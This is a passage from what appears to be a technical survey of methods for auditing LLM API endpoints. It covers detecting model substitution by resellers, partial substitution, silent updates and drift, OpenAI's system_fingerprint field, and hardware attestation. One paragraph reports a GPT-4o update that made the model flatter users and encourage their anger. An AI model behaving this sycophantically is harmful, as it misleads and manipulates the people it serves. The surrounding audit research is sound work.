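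The audit also found a distance of 0.141 between Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B, about the same as the usual distance between two halves of one model's answers. Parikh had also found that the two models were each other's closest match. This agreement makes a chance match unlikely, although both methods rely on one-word answers and could share a weakness. A large distance doesn't rule out common descent. Nvidia built Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super from Llama 3.3, but it was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model.

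### The same model at different providers

OpenRouter often sends requests for one model to several providers. Bruckner had enough answers to compare at least two providers for 31 models, which gave 34 pairs. Comparing the providers in each pair shows how much the serving setup affects a model's answers.

| Comparison | Median distance |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the answers from one deployment | 0.140 |
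| The same model at two providers | 0.227 |
| Two different models | 0.463 |

The 0.140 is mostly sampling noise. Changing the provider adds 0.087 to it and changing the model adds 0.323, so a different provider typically has roughly a quarter of the effect of a different model.

That is enough to make verification noticeably worse. When the reference came from another provider, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.971 to 0.880, which means the chance that a random impostor looks closer to the reference than a genuine endpoint does rose from about 3% to 12%.

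Some provider pairs differed much more than the median, and ten of the 34 were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner describes these ten as differing more than two distinct models typically do, which overstates the result, since the median distance between different models is 0.463. Even so, a customer who set a threshold to catch 95% of substitutes would also flag 29% of the 34 provider pairs.

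The largest distance, 0.716, was between Llama 3.2 3B at Cloudflare and at Parasail. GPT-4 at Microsoft's Azure and at OpenAI differed by 0.392. Azure is a documented channel for OpenAI's models, so a different version or configuration is a more likely explanation for that difference than a secret substitution.

Lowering the temperature to zero reduced the disagreement but did not remove it. Within one provider, repeated answers to a prompt agreed in 90.4% of cases. When Bruckner pooled the answers from all providers of a model, agreement fell to 84.5%. Stored answers don't seem to explain the differences. Of 2,040 cases in which a model gave only one answer at temperature 1, only 14 had unusually fast replies, and none was fast enough to suggest that the service was reusing a stored answer.

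In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) present IRIS, a more sensitive test that asks models for random digits and strings. It distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open model. They attribute this to quantisation and differences in the software that does the arithmetic. The share of endpoints that an audit finds to be "different" therefore depends on how sensitive its test is as well as on what the providers do.

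Bruckner's results apply to short, separate questions with a fixed system prompt. He expects the fingerprints to survive rewording but did not test this. He also did not test them after long conversations or over several months.

### Unofficial resellers

Zhang and colleagues audited "shadow APIs", services that resell closed models, often in regions the developers don't serve, without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models on each of three popular ones.

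LLMmap identified the wrong model at 11 of these 24 endpoints (45.83%). At another three (12.5%), it identified the right model but measured a distance more than 1.25 times that of the official service. These percentages describe only three resellers, not the whole market. The resellers had five, two and four failures out of eight endpoints each, and endpoints at one reseller may share a supplier and fail together.

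Some of the 11 mismatches are more convincing than others. In four, the identified model came from a different developer: GLM-4-9B instead of GPT-5 at two resellers, Qwen2.5-7B instead of GPT-4o-mini, and Gemma 2 9B instead of DeepSeek-Chat. The other seven were within one model family, and in four of those the identified model was larger or newer than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A reseller has little reason to supply a more expensive model than the customer paid for, and LLMmap often confuses closely related models. In two more of the seven, LLMmap identified DeepSeek-Reasoner as DeepSeek-Chat, which could mean that the reseller had switched reasoning off.

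The researchers also ran the MMD test against the official services for all eight models, using one mathematics and one science benchmark. Grouping the results by LLMmap's verdict shows how well the two methods agree.

| LLMmap's verdict | Endpoints | MMD rejected on both benchmarks | On one | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model | 11 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Right model, large distance | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
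| Right model | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

This agreement is strong evidence that most of LLMmap's flags reflect real differences in the answers. It is weaker evidence of model substitution, because a hidden system prompt or a different temperature could trigger both tests.

The estimated share of endpoints that served a substitute depends heavily on LLMmap's false-positive rate. The formula for $\pi$ gives 47% with the 3% false-positive rate and 5% miss rate from Zhang and colleagues' controlled test. But in *KBF*'s comparison, LLMmap flagged 5 of 16 honest endpoints, and using that 31% false-positive rate lowers the estimate to 23%. The four endpoints (17%) that LLMmap matched to a different developer's model are the best candidates for real substitution.

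An endpoint can also pass the identity test and still perform worse than the official service. LLMmap recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% at the official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the right model with little or no reasoning.

*KBF*'s field audit flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, and six claimed to serve Claude models. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, and the test flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on one. These comparisons are within each platform, so general differences between platforms can't explain the result. The cheaper version might still be the right model with different settings.

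### When only some requests go to a substitute

A service can also use a substitute model for only part of its traffic. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for this at ten commercial gateways, which offer many companies' models through one interface. Their tool, GateScope, sends each of 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography five times. It then classifies each answer by features such as its correctness, length and number of reasoning steps.

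At OpenAI's own service, GateScope classified 97% of GPT-5's answers as GPT-5. At the nine gateways that offered the model, the figure ranged from 13% to 97%. A score of 48% could mean that a gateway sends about half of its requests to other models, but a different system prompt or amount of reasoning could also make many of the genuine model's answers look unfamiliar. Lin and colleagues validated the classifiers on official services with fixed settings, so their tests don't show how often such changes have this effect.

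Other measurements can make a low score more or less suspicious. One gateway scored 62% for GPT-4o, compared with 98% at the official service. In repeated 25-turn conversations, its GPT-4o passed only 6 of 15 memory checks, while the official one passed all 15. The gateway could have been using a weaker model or deleting old messages to save money. Another gateway scored 90% for GPT-4o but charged 63% more than the total calculated from its own prices and reported token counts.

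IRIS tries to estimate the share $\epsilon$ of requests that a substitute answers. It looks for "tells", answers that the genuine model rarely gives. If tells make up a share $a$ of the genuine model's answers, a share $q$ of the substitute's and a share $t$ of the answers from the service under test, the estimate is

$$\hat\epsilon = \frac{t-a}{q-a}$$

For example, if $a = 2\%$, $q = 52\%$ and $t = 17\%$, the substitute answers 30% of requests. The genuine model would produce at least one tell in 20 requests a third of the time, so the tester has to count tells rather than rely on a single one.

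The number of requests needed depends on how distinctive the tells are. Halving $\epsilon$ roughly doubles the number if the genuine model almost never produces them, but quadruples it if the two models often give the same answers.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin simulated partial substitution by mixing real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter. With 80 requests and a substitute answering 30% of them, the IRIS method detected the mixture 85% of the time, with 1.7% false positives. It typically estimated the substitute's share to within about four percentage points. When only the temperature changed, the estimated share was 4%, compared with 53% when the model changed, so the method tolerates temperature changes well.

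The 85% detection rate covers 218 of the 272 pairs of models. The other 54 pairs were too similar to distinguish reliably, often because the models were close relatives. If IRIS missed all of those, its overall detection rate would be 68%. Its false-positive rate may also be higher elsewhere, since it flagged 4 of 16 honest endpoints in *KBF*'s comparison. Across the six configurations described earlier, IRIS flagged 6 of 30 honest endpoints, far fewer than LLMmap or the MMD test. *KBF*'s own method flagged none, but researchers may unintentionally favour their own method when they compare it with others.

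Cai and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about text-only tests. Classifiers distinguished a model from its quantised copy only about half the time, no better than guessing. The MMD test lost power when a provider substituted only some requests. The classifier result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' success with quantised models, probably because a classifier judging single replies can't detect a small change in how often each reply occurs. Cai and colleagues considered log probabilities and trusted hardware as alternatives, but both require the provider to supply more than text.

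### How likely a flag is to be right

Suppose 5% of endpoints on a market serve a substitute, and a test has Bruckner's error rate of 7.3% in both directions. The share of correct flags is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.05 \times 0.927}{0.05 \times 0.927 + 0.95 \times 0.073} \approx 40\%$$

If 1% of endpoints served a substitute, 11% of flags would be correct, compared with 93% if half did. A flag against an unofficial reseller with an undocumented supplier therefore deserves more weight than the same flag against a provider in a market where substitution is rare. In Parikh's audit, for instance, 92 of 96 endpoints matched the model they claimed to serve.

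The 7.3% is also optimistic when the reference comes from another provider. If a customer uses the threshold that catches 95% of substitutes, and honest providers differ as often as in Bruckner's 34 pairs, only about 15% of flags would be correct at a 5% substitution rate.

### Checking a flag

An audit can flag a service for many reasons other than model substitution. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested 16 recent models with five multiple-choice probes and 250 requests per audit. They detected complete substitution at high rates, but for some models even minor configuration changes made the test reject the genuine model. The table lists common harmless causes and a way to investigate each.

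| Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|
| The provider adds a system prompt or wrapper | Whether the bill shows more input tokens than the message contains |
| The temperature is different | Whether one change of temperature explains the differences on all prompts |
| The weights have lower precision | Whether the provider discloses this, and whether a reference at that precision matches |
| Reasoning is on at only one endpoint | Whether the bill shows many more output tokens than the visible answer contains |
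| The model name points to another version | Whether an earlier or later version matches better |
| A safety rule blocks or reroutes requests | Whether the differences occur only on sensitive prompts |
| The service reuses stored answers | Whether identical answers arrive unusually fast |
| The service changes the format of the text | Whether the raw replies differ in spaces or punctuation |

Token counts and response labels are useful but weak evidence, because a dishonest reseller can falsify them.

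A marketplace may send successive requests to different providers, so a reference collected there can mix several configurations. *KBF* avoids this by using one provider for each reference and disabling automatic switching.

References from several trustworthy providers are better still, because they show how much honest providers' services normally differ. As with references at several temperatures, allowing for this variation lets more close substitutes pass, so the approach is better suited to finding crude substitutions than quantised weights.

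Confirming a result with a second method further reduces false accusations. In the controlled test of Zhang and colleagues, LLMmap had a false positive rate of 3% and a miss rate of 5%, while the MMD test had a false positive rate of 4.7% and a miss rate of 18.7%. If their errors were independent and 5% of endpoints served a substitute, the two rules for combining the methods would perform as follows.

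| Rule | Substitutes caught | Honest endpoints flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either test fails | 99% | 7.5% | 41% |
| Flag only if both fail | 77% | 0.14% | 97% |

Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to avoid an endpoint if it fails either test. That is sensible for someone choosing a service, because rejecting an honest one does little harm. Anyone who wants to accuse a provider publicly should require the endpoint to fail both. Even then, 97% is too optimistic, since the errors are not really independent. A hidden system prompt can make an endpoint fail both tests, so the second method should use a different kind of evidence, such as answers to factual questions at the edge of the model's knowledge.

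None of these practices can guarantee the detection of a provider that deliberately tries to evade the test.

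## Repeated measurement: silent updates and drift

A one-time audit can compare an endpoint with reference answers collected the same week. A customer who keeps using the endpoint has to test it repeatedly, usually against stored answers, and the developer may have changed the genuine model since those answers were collected. A change over time in the behaviour behind an unchanged model name is called drift, and it makes the stored answers out of date.

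Let $P_0$ be the distribution of official answers when the tester collected the reference, $P_t$ the official distribution now, and $Q_t$ the endpoint's distribution now. The customer wants to know whether $Q_t$ matches $P_t$, but the test measures the distance $d(P_0, Q_t)$. An honest reseller passes on the current official model, so $Q_t = P_t$ and

$$d(P_0, Q_t) = d(P_0, P_t)$$

The test then measures only the drift, and a substitute at the same distance from the old reference would give the same number. A stale reference can also make the test miss an outdated model. If a reseller still serves a faulty version that the developer has replaced, the reseller's answers match the old reference.

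### What changes behind a name

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) distinguish between changes to the model, to the system around it, and to the surface through which people use it, such as an app. They call an update silent when no public notice links it to a named version and a date.

New weights are the most obvious cause. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that led GPT-4o to flatter ChatGPT's users and encourage their anger and doubts. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The name GPT-4o therefore stood for at least three configurations within six days. OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle.

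Providers intentionally reuse some model names for new versions. DeepSeek used the name `deepseek-chat` for ten documented releases over 19 months. These updates weren't silent, but they would still have misled a tester who relied on the name and didn't read the release notes.

A product can also change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent to three such changes in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort for about five weeks. A bug made the software discard the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. A new line in the system prompt limited answer length for four days and contributed to a 3% drop on one evaluation.

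None of these changes affected Anthropic's API, so a monitor that used the API would have found nothing. Even a monitor that used Claude Code would have missed the second fault if it started a fresh session for every probe. Testers therefore need to use the same product as users do, and in a similar way. With chatbots, they can't easily tell which model version they are testing. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven companies that offer both a chatbot and an API, and none disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running.

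A change to the safety layer can have the same effect. For example, Anthropic's new biology classifier changed how often Fable 5 handed questions to another model.

Faults in routing and serving software often affect only part of the traffic. The Claude Sonnet 4 routing error affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August 2025 and reached 16% after a routine load-balancing change on 29 August. At 0.8%, a monitor that sent 15 separate probes had an 11% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so a tester who sent every probe in one conversation might have had almost all of them misrouted or almost none. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. On Google's Vertex AI, the error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests.

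Two software faults overlapped with the routing error. One began on 25 August and occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. It affected Anthropic's own API but not other companies' platforms, so a tester who compared the API with another platform that week could have wrongly blamed the other platform. The repairs also changed the answers slightly, because the corrected code can treat tokens near the top-p cut-off differently. A reference from July might therefore not have exactly matched answers from late September, even though everything was working again.

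Anthropic was slow to find these faults partly because its benchmarks didn't detect them, since Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. A fingerprint based on answer frequencies could detect such a fault sooner if enough probes reach the affected servers.

Quantisation leaves less of a public record. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven companies that host other developers' models and found that only Together AI publishes the numerical precision of each model. The other six could switch a model from 16-bit to 8-bit weights without notice.

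### Early evidence and log probabilities

In the best-known early study of drift, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared ChatGPT's models in March and June 2023. They found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) point out that the study compared explicitly different versions. The result is therefore good evidence that an update can change behaviour a great deal, but it isn't evidence of a silent update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites the same result but describes the drop as happening without any version change.

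Benchmarks are also an expensive way to monitor an endpoint. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Chauvin and colleagues reduced the cost by using log probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, which some services return alongside the text. Their method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Server noise makes these numbers fluctuate, so the tester averages several requests. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ in two periods, and $K$ different tokens occurred, the test statistic is

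$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\big|$$

In the laboratory, this method detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Across 290 altered copies of five open models, its average area under the ROC curve was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test. The method was worse at detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. One LoRA step moved a small Qwen model's weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step did.

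The researchers then checked 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 hourly samples with the next 24 and reported a change only when $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A value of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so this rule was far less sensitive than the laboratory test. It still found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The table shows the providers with more than two endpoint-years of monitoring (an endpoint-year is one endpoint watched for a year, or two for six months each).

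| Provider | Changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0.0 |

The average over all ten providers was 0.86. OpenAI's observed rate was zero, but the observation was short enough that the true rate could be as high as about 0.4.

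Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. If the OpenAI, Azure and xAI endpoints are counted as closed and the rest as open, the open ones changed about four times as often. Publishing the weights doesn't make a hosted model stable, because a host can still change the precision, software or hardware, or serve different weights under the same name.

### Monitoring with text alone

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues designed B3IT for these endpoints. It uses prompts whose most likely first tokens are tied. A search of 131 commercial endpoints found at least one such prompt for 78% of them.

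In the live trial, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints, drawn from an earlier list, for 23 days. They used up to five prompts per endpoint and sent each one three times every 24 hours. They counted a change as lasting if the average distance from the reference stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. A distance of about 0.5 typically means that a tie between two tokens has given way to a single answer.

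Eight endpoints changed in this way. One was at Together AI, whose changelog confirms that the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different and larger model, on 29 January 2026. Two others served DeepSeek-V3-0324, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Those two providers may have switched to a newer version of the model, as Together AI had done on 23 January.

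Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The two studies covered different endpoints and used different rules, and with only eight changes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one to five per endpoint-year.

The four-day rule makes a chance alarm very unlikely, but it also misses short-lived changes. It would probably have missed the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI began to withdraw three days after completing the rollout. Hourly checks, which cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, would shorten the delay if the tester also shortened the waiting period.

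Once a model has changed, its old ties may be gone and the tester may have to find new ones. Leshin and colleagues avoid this in their system, Stability Monitor, by using the same prompts for every endpoint. It works in four steps:

1. The system sends 800 short requests, several per prompt, and converts the first token of each answer into a vector, so that it can measure how far apart two tokens are.
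2. For each prompt, it calculates the energy distance between the new vectors and those of a baseline fingerprint. With $X$ and $X'$ drawn from one set and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the other, this is

$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

3. It adds up the distances over all prompts and obtains a p-value by shuffling the labels, as in the MMD test.
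4. It combines the p-values collected since the baseline. If the combined evidence passes a threshold, it records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

In the tests on known changes described earlier, each intervention produced exactly one recorded change, with no false alarms before or after. The paper doesn't give the number of repetitions, so this result isn't enough to show that the false-alarm rate is low.

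In November 2025, Stability Monitor tracked Kimi K2 at several providers. It detected no changes at the endpoint of Moonshot, the model's developer, but detected one with almost every new fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint. DeepInfra is unlikely to have updated the model every few hours. It may have spread requests over machines with different hardware or software, in which case each new baseline described only the mix of machines at that moment. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that such routing makes it hard to distinguish a change from permanent instability.

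Stability Monitor's fixed prompts are convenient but need many more requests than B3IT. At one fingerprint every four hours, Stability Monitor sends about 1.75 million requests a year to one endpoint, while B3IT with five prompts would send about 33,000.

### OpenAI's system_fingerprint field

A provider could spare testers this work by labelling each configuration. OpenAI's API has returned a field called `system_fingerprint`, which OpenAI says identifies the backend configuration that served the request. Despite its name, the field is a label that OpenAI assigns, not a fingerprint calculated from the model's answers.

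Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 values of this field between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt from the same account at temperature zero with a fixed seed, in batches of 100 requests.

| Model name | Share of the most common value | Different values |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
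| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no endpoint was stable, including those with dated names. They kept their own settings fixed, so the variation must have come from OpenAI's side. The undated name gpt-4o probably pointed to the August version, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, because 121 of that version's 129 values also occurred for gpt-4o, while the other two dated versions of GPT-4o shared no values with gpt-4o.

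But a new value in the field doesn't prove that the weights or the answers changed. The study didn't test whether answers under different labels differed, and OpenAI hasn't documented exactly what a new value means. The log-probability study found no change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025. It covered an earlier period and used a high threshold for detecting change, but labels may well rotate while the model's behaviour stays almost the same.

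An unchanged value would also be weak evidence, because the customer has to trust OpenAI to assign it consistently and any reseller to pass it on honestly. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and omits it from the newer Responses API.

### Keeping the reference current

The easiest precaution is to request a dated snapshot, a version that the developer promises not to replace. Abraham and Bucknall found that five of nine developers document such versions, but only two publish which versions their undated names currently point to. An undated name can also refer to a fixed version, as Anthropic's names do from Claude 4.6 onwards.

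A dated model name doesn't guarantee that the same model will answer, either. In the Google forum thread *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a reply to a customer's complaint confirmed that requests for the 05-06 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro now went to the general gemini-2.5-pro. Snapshots also expire. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it for another 143 days. During that time, Bedrock customers could no longer collect a fresh reference from Anthropic.

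The host Replicate goes further and identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents. Customers can use the hash to request the exact same deployment later, but they must trust Replicate to run it.

Scheduled renewal limits the age of a reference. If changes occur at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per year, the probability that a reference is out of date after $t$ years is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

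At the log-probability study's average rate of 0.86 changes a year, the chance that a reference is outdated is 7% after one month, 35% after six months and 58% after a year. At Fireworks's rate, it would be 17% after one month. At the average rate, a tester who renews the reference every month would use an outdated one in about 3.5% of checks, and weekly renewal would reduce this to 0.8%. Bruckner's audit of one-word answers cost about 21 cents per model on average, so repeating it weekly would cost about $11 a year per model.

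The new reference has to come from a trusted source. If the tester renews it from the endpoint under test after the model has been substituted, the substitute becomes the new standard. Renewing it this way can also hide gradual changes if each step is too small to trigger an alarm. Keeping the old references and occasionally comparing the endpoint with the oldest one reduces this risk.

Collecting the reference at the same time as the test answers, as LINEUP does, removes most of the problem. But the tester has to pay for official answers at every check, and an honest provider that installs an update a few days after the developer will look like it is serving the wrong model during those days.

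A stable control endpoint helps testers detect errors in their own setup. The tester could run a small open model on a local machine, with fixed software and batch size, and send it the same probes through the same script. If the control and the commercial endpoint appear to change at the same moment, the script is the likely cause. A local control won't reveal changes at a marketplace that relays requests to the commercial model. On 24 September 2025, for instance, requests for GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter began to require an output limit of at least 16 tokens, while OpenAI's own API still accepted a limit of one. A second control at another endpoint on the same marketplace could help identify a change that affects the marketplace generally.

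Some of these measures may conflict with a provider's terms of service. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample either restrict benchmarking or have broad rules against competing products that could cover it.

### Correcting for daily tests

Suppose a tester checks an unchanged endpoint every day at a significance level of 1%. The test will produce 3.65 false alarms a year on average. If the daily results are independent, the probability of at least one is

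$$1 - 0.99^{365} \approx 97.4\%$$

To keep the yearly probability at 1%, the tester can divide the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.01/365, or about 0.000027. This correction makes each test less sensitive. With the approximation used for the yes-or-no prompt, a test with 80% power needs about 2.2 times as many answers at the stricter level. A permutation test also needs at least 36,500 shuffles, because fewer can't produce a p-value that small.

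Another rule is to wait for alarms on two consecutive days. At the 1% level, two consecutive false alarms occur in about 3.6% of years. That figure assumes the errors are independent, but they aren't when every daily check uses the same stored reference. If the reference happened to contain an unusual set of answers, every later check would tend to look suspicious.

Leshin and colleagues use e-values, which let a tester look at the evidence after every check. An e-value is a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. The tester can multiply the e-values of independent checks, and the probability that the product ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues. One common way to convert a p-value is

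$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

A p-value of 0.01 becomes 5, so three in a row multiply to 125 and raise an alarm. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0.7 and reduces the accumulated evidence. A faint change that gave a p-value of about 0.15 at every check would take about 18 checks to detect, the same number that Stability Monitor took to detect the small drop in temperature. Leshin and colleagues don't publish their conversion or threshold, so the agreement may be a coincidence. They also don't explain how they allow for the dependence between p-values that share a baseline.

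### Attestation by hardware

None of these methods proves which configuration produced an answer, but hardware attestation could come much closer. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider that runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware designed to prevent unnoticed changes to the software inside. The provider commits to the weights and settings at the start, and the environment signs each answer with its own key. A hardware report links that key to the configuration, so a customer can check the signature without seeing the weights.

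Attestation would expose even a provider that tuned a new model to imitate the old one on known probes. But the customer has to trust the provider to set up the environment correctly, and the method fails if the provider controls the whole attestation system. It also requires suitable hardware, considerable engineering work and a system for managing keys, which commercial AI services largely lack. A customer can't introduce it without the provider's cooperation.

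A provider could also prove its computation mathematically, but zkLLM, a 2024 method for doing this, takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. TOPLOC, a 2025 method, requires less computation, but both methods need the provider's cooperation.

Attestation would also flag harmless changes. If each value of `system_fingerprint` stood for a separate configuration, an auditor of gpt-4.1 would have had to approve 223 of them in two months. A practical scheme would need separate reports for the weights, the system prompt and the serving software, so that a routine software update didn't invalidate the other two reports.

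### Separating monitoring from identification

A monitor and an identity test need different thresholds, because a monitor should flag any lasting change and an identity test should ignore small ones. With the distances from Bruckner's audit, a threshold of 0.18 would flag a typical change of serving setup, while one of 0.35 would ignore that but still flag a typical change of model.

The tester can run both kinds of test and interpret the results together.

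| | Answers still match the named model | Answers no longer match, or never did |
|---|---|---|
| No change detected | No sign of a problem | The endpoint may have served another model from the start, or the identity reference is out of date |
| Change detected | Possibly a minor update, a new system prompt, quantisation or different hardware | Possibly a substitution, a redirected name or a major new version |

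The identity test can run rarely, or only after the monitor raises an alarm, which keeps the number of queries low. The two tests also need different probes, with border inputs for the monitor and prompts with stable answers for the identity test.

Ristea and Mavroudis also recommend splitting the probes into a public set, which lets others repeat the check, and a private set that changes over time. If only the private probes detect a change, the provider may have adapted its service to the public ones.

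### From an alarm to a cause

An alarm shows roughly when a change happened but usually not what caused it, because different changes, such as new weights and a lower temperature, can affect the answers in the same way. Log probabilities contain more detail and occasionally narrow down the possible causes. At one Chutes endpoint, the decoded tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which points to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the component that converts between text and tokens.

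Asking the provider doesn't always help. When Chauvin and colleagues contacted four companies about suspected changes in the summer of 2025, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The log-probability study and the B3IT trial found 45 changes in total, and a public record confirms the cause of only one.

Public notices can be just as vague at first. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), an incident notice from 27 October, initially listed three affected API services and gave no cause. Release notes are more useful for new models than for changes to existing ones. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of nine developers publish them, but only four describe how particular versions' behaviour changed, and only two point out changes relevant to safety.

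They propose requiring providers to log every change to system prompts, safety classifiers, routing, tools and similar components within a fixed period. A tester could then compare the date of an alarm with the log, as Chauvin and colleagues did with Together AI's changelog.
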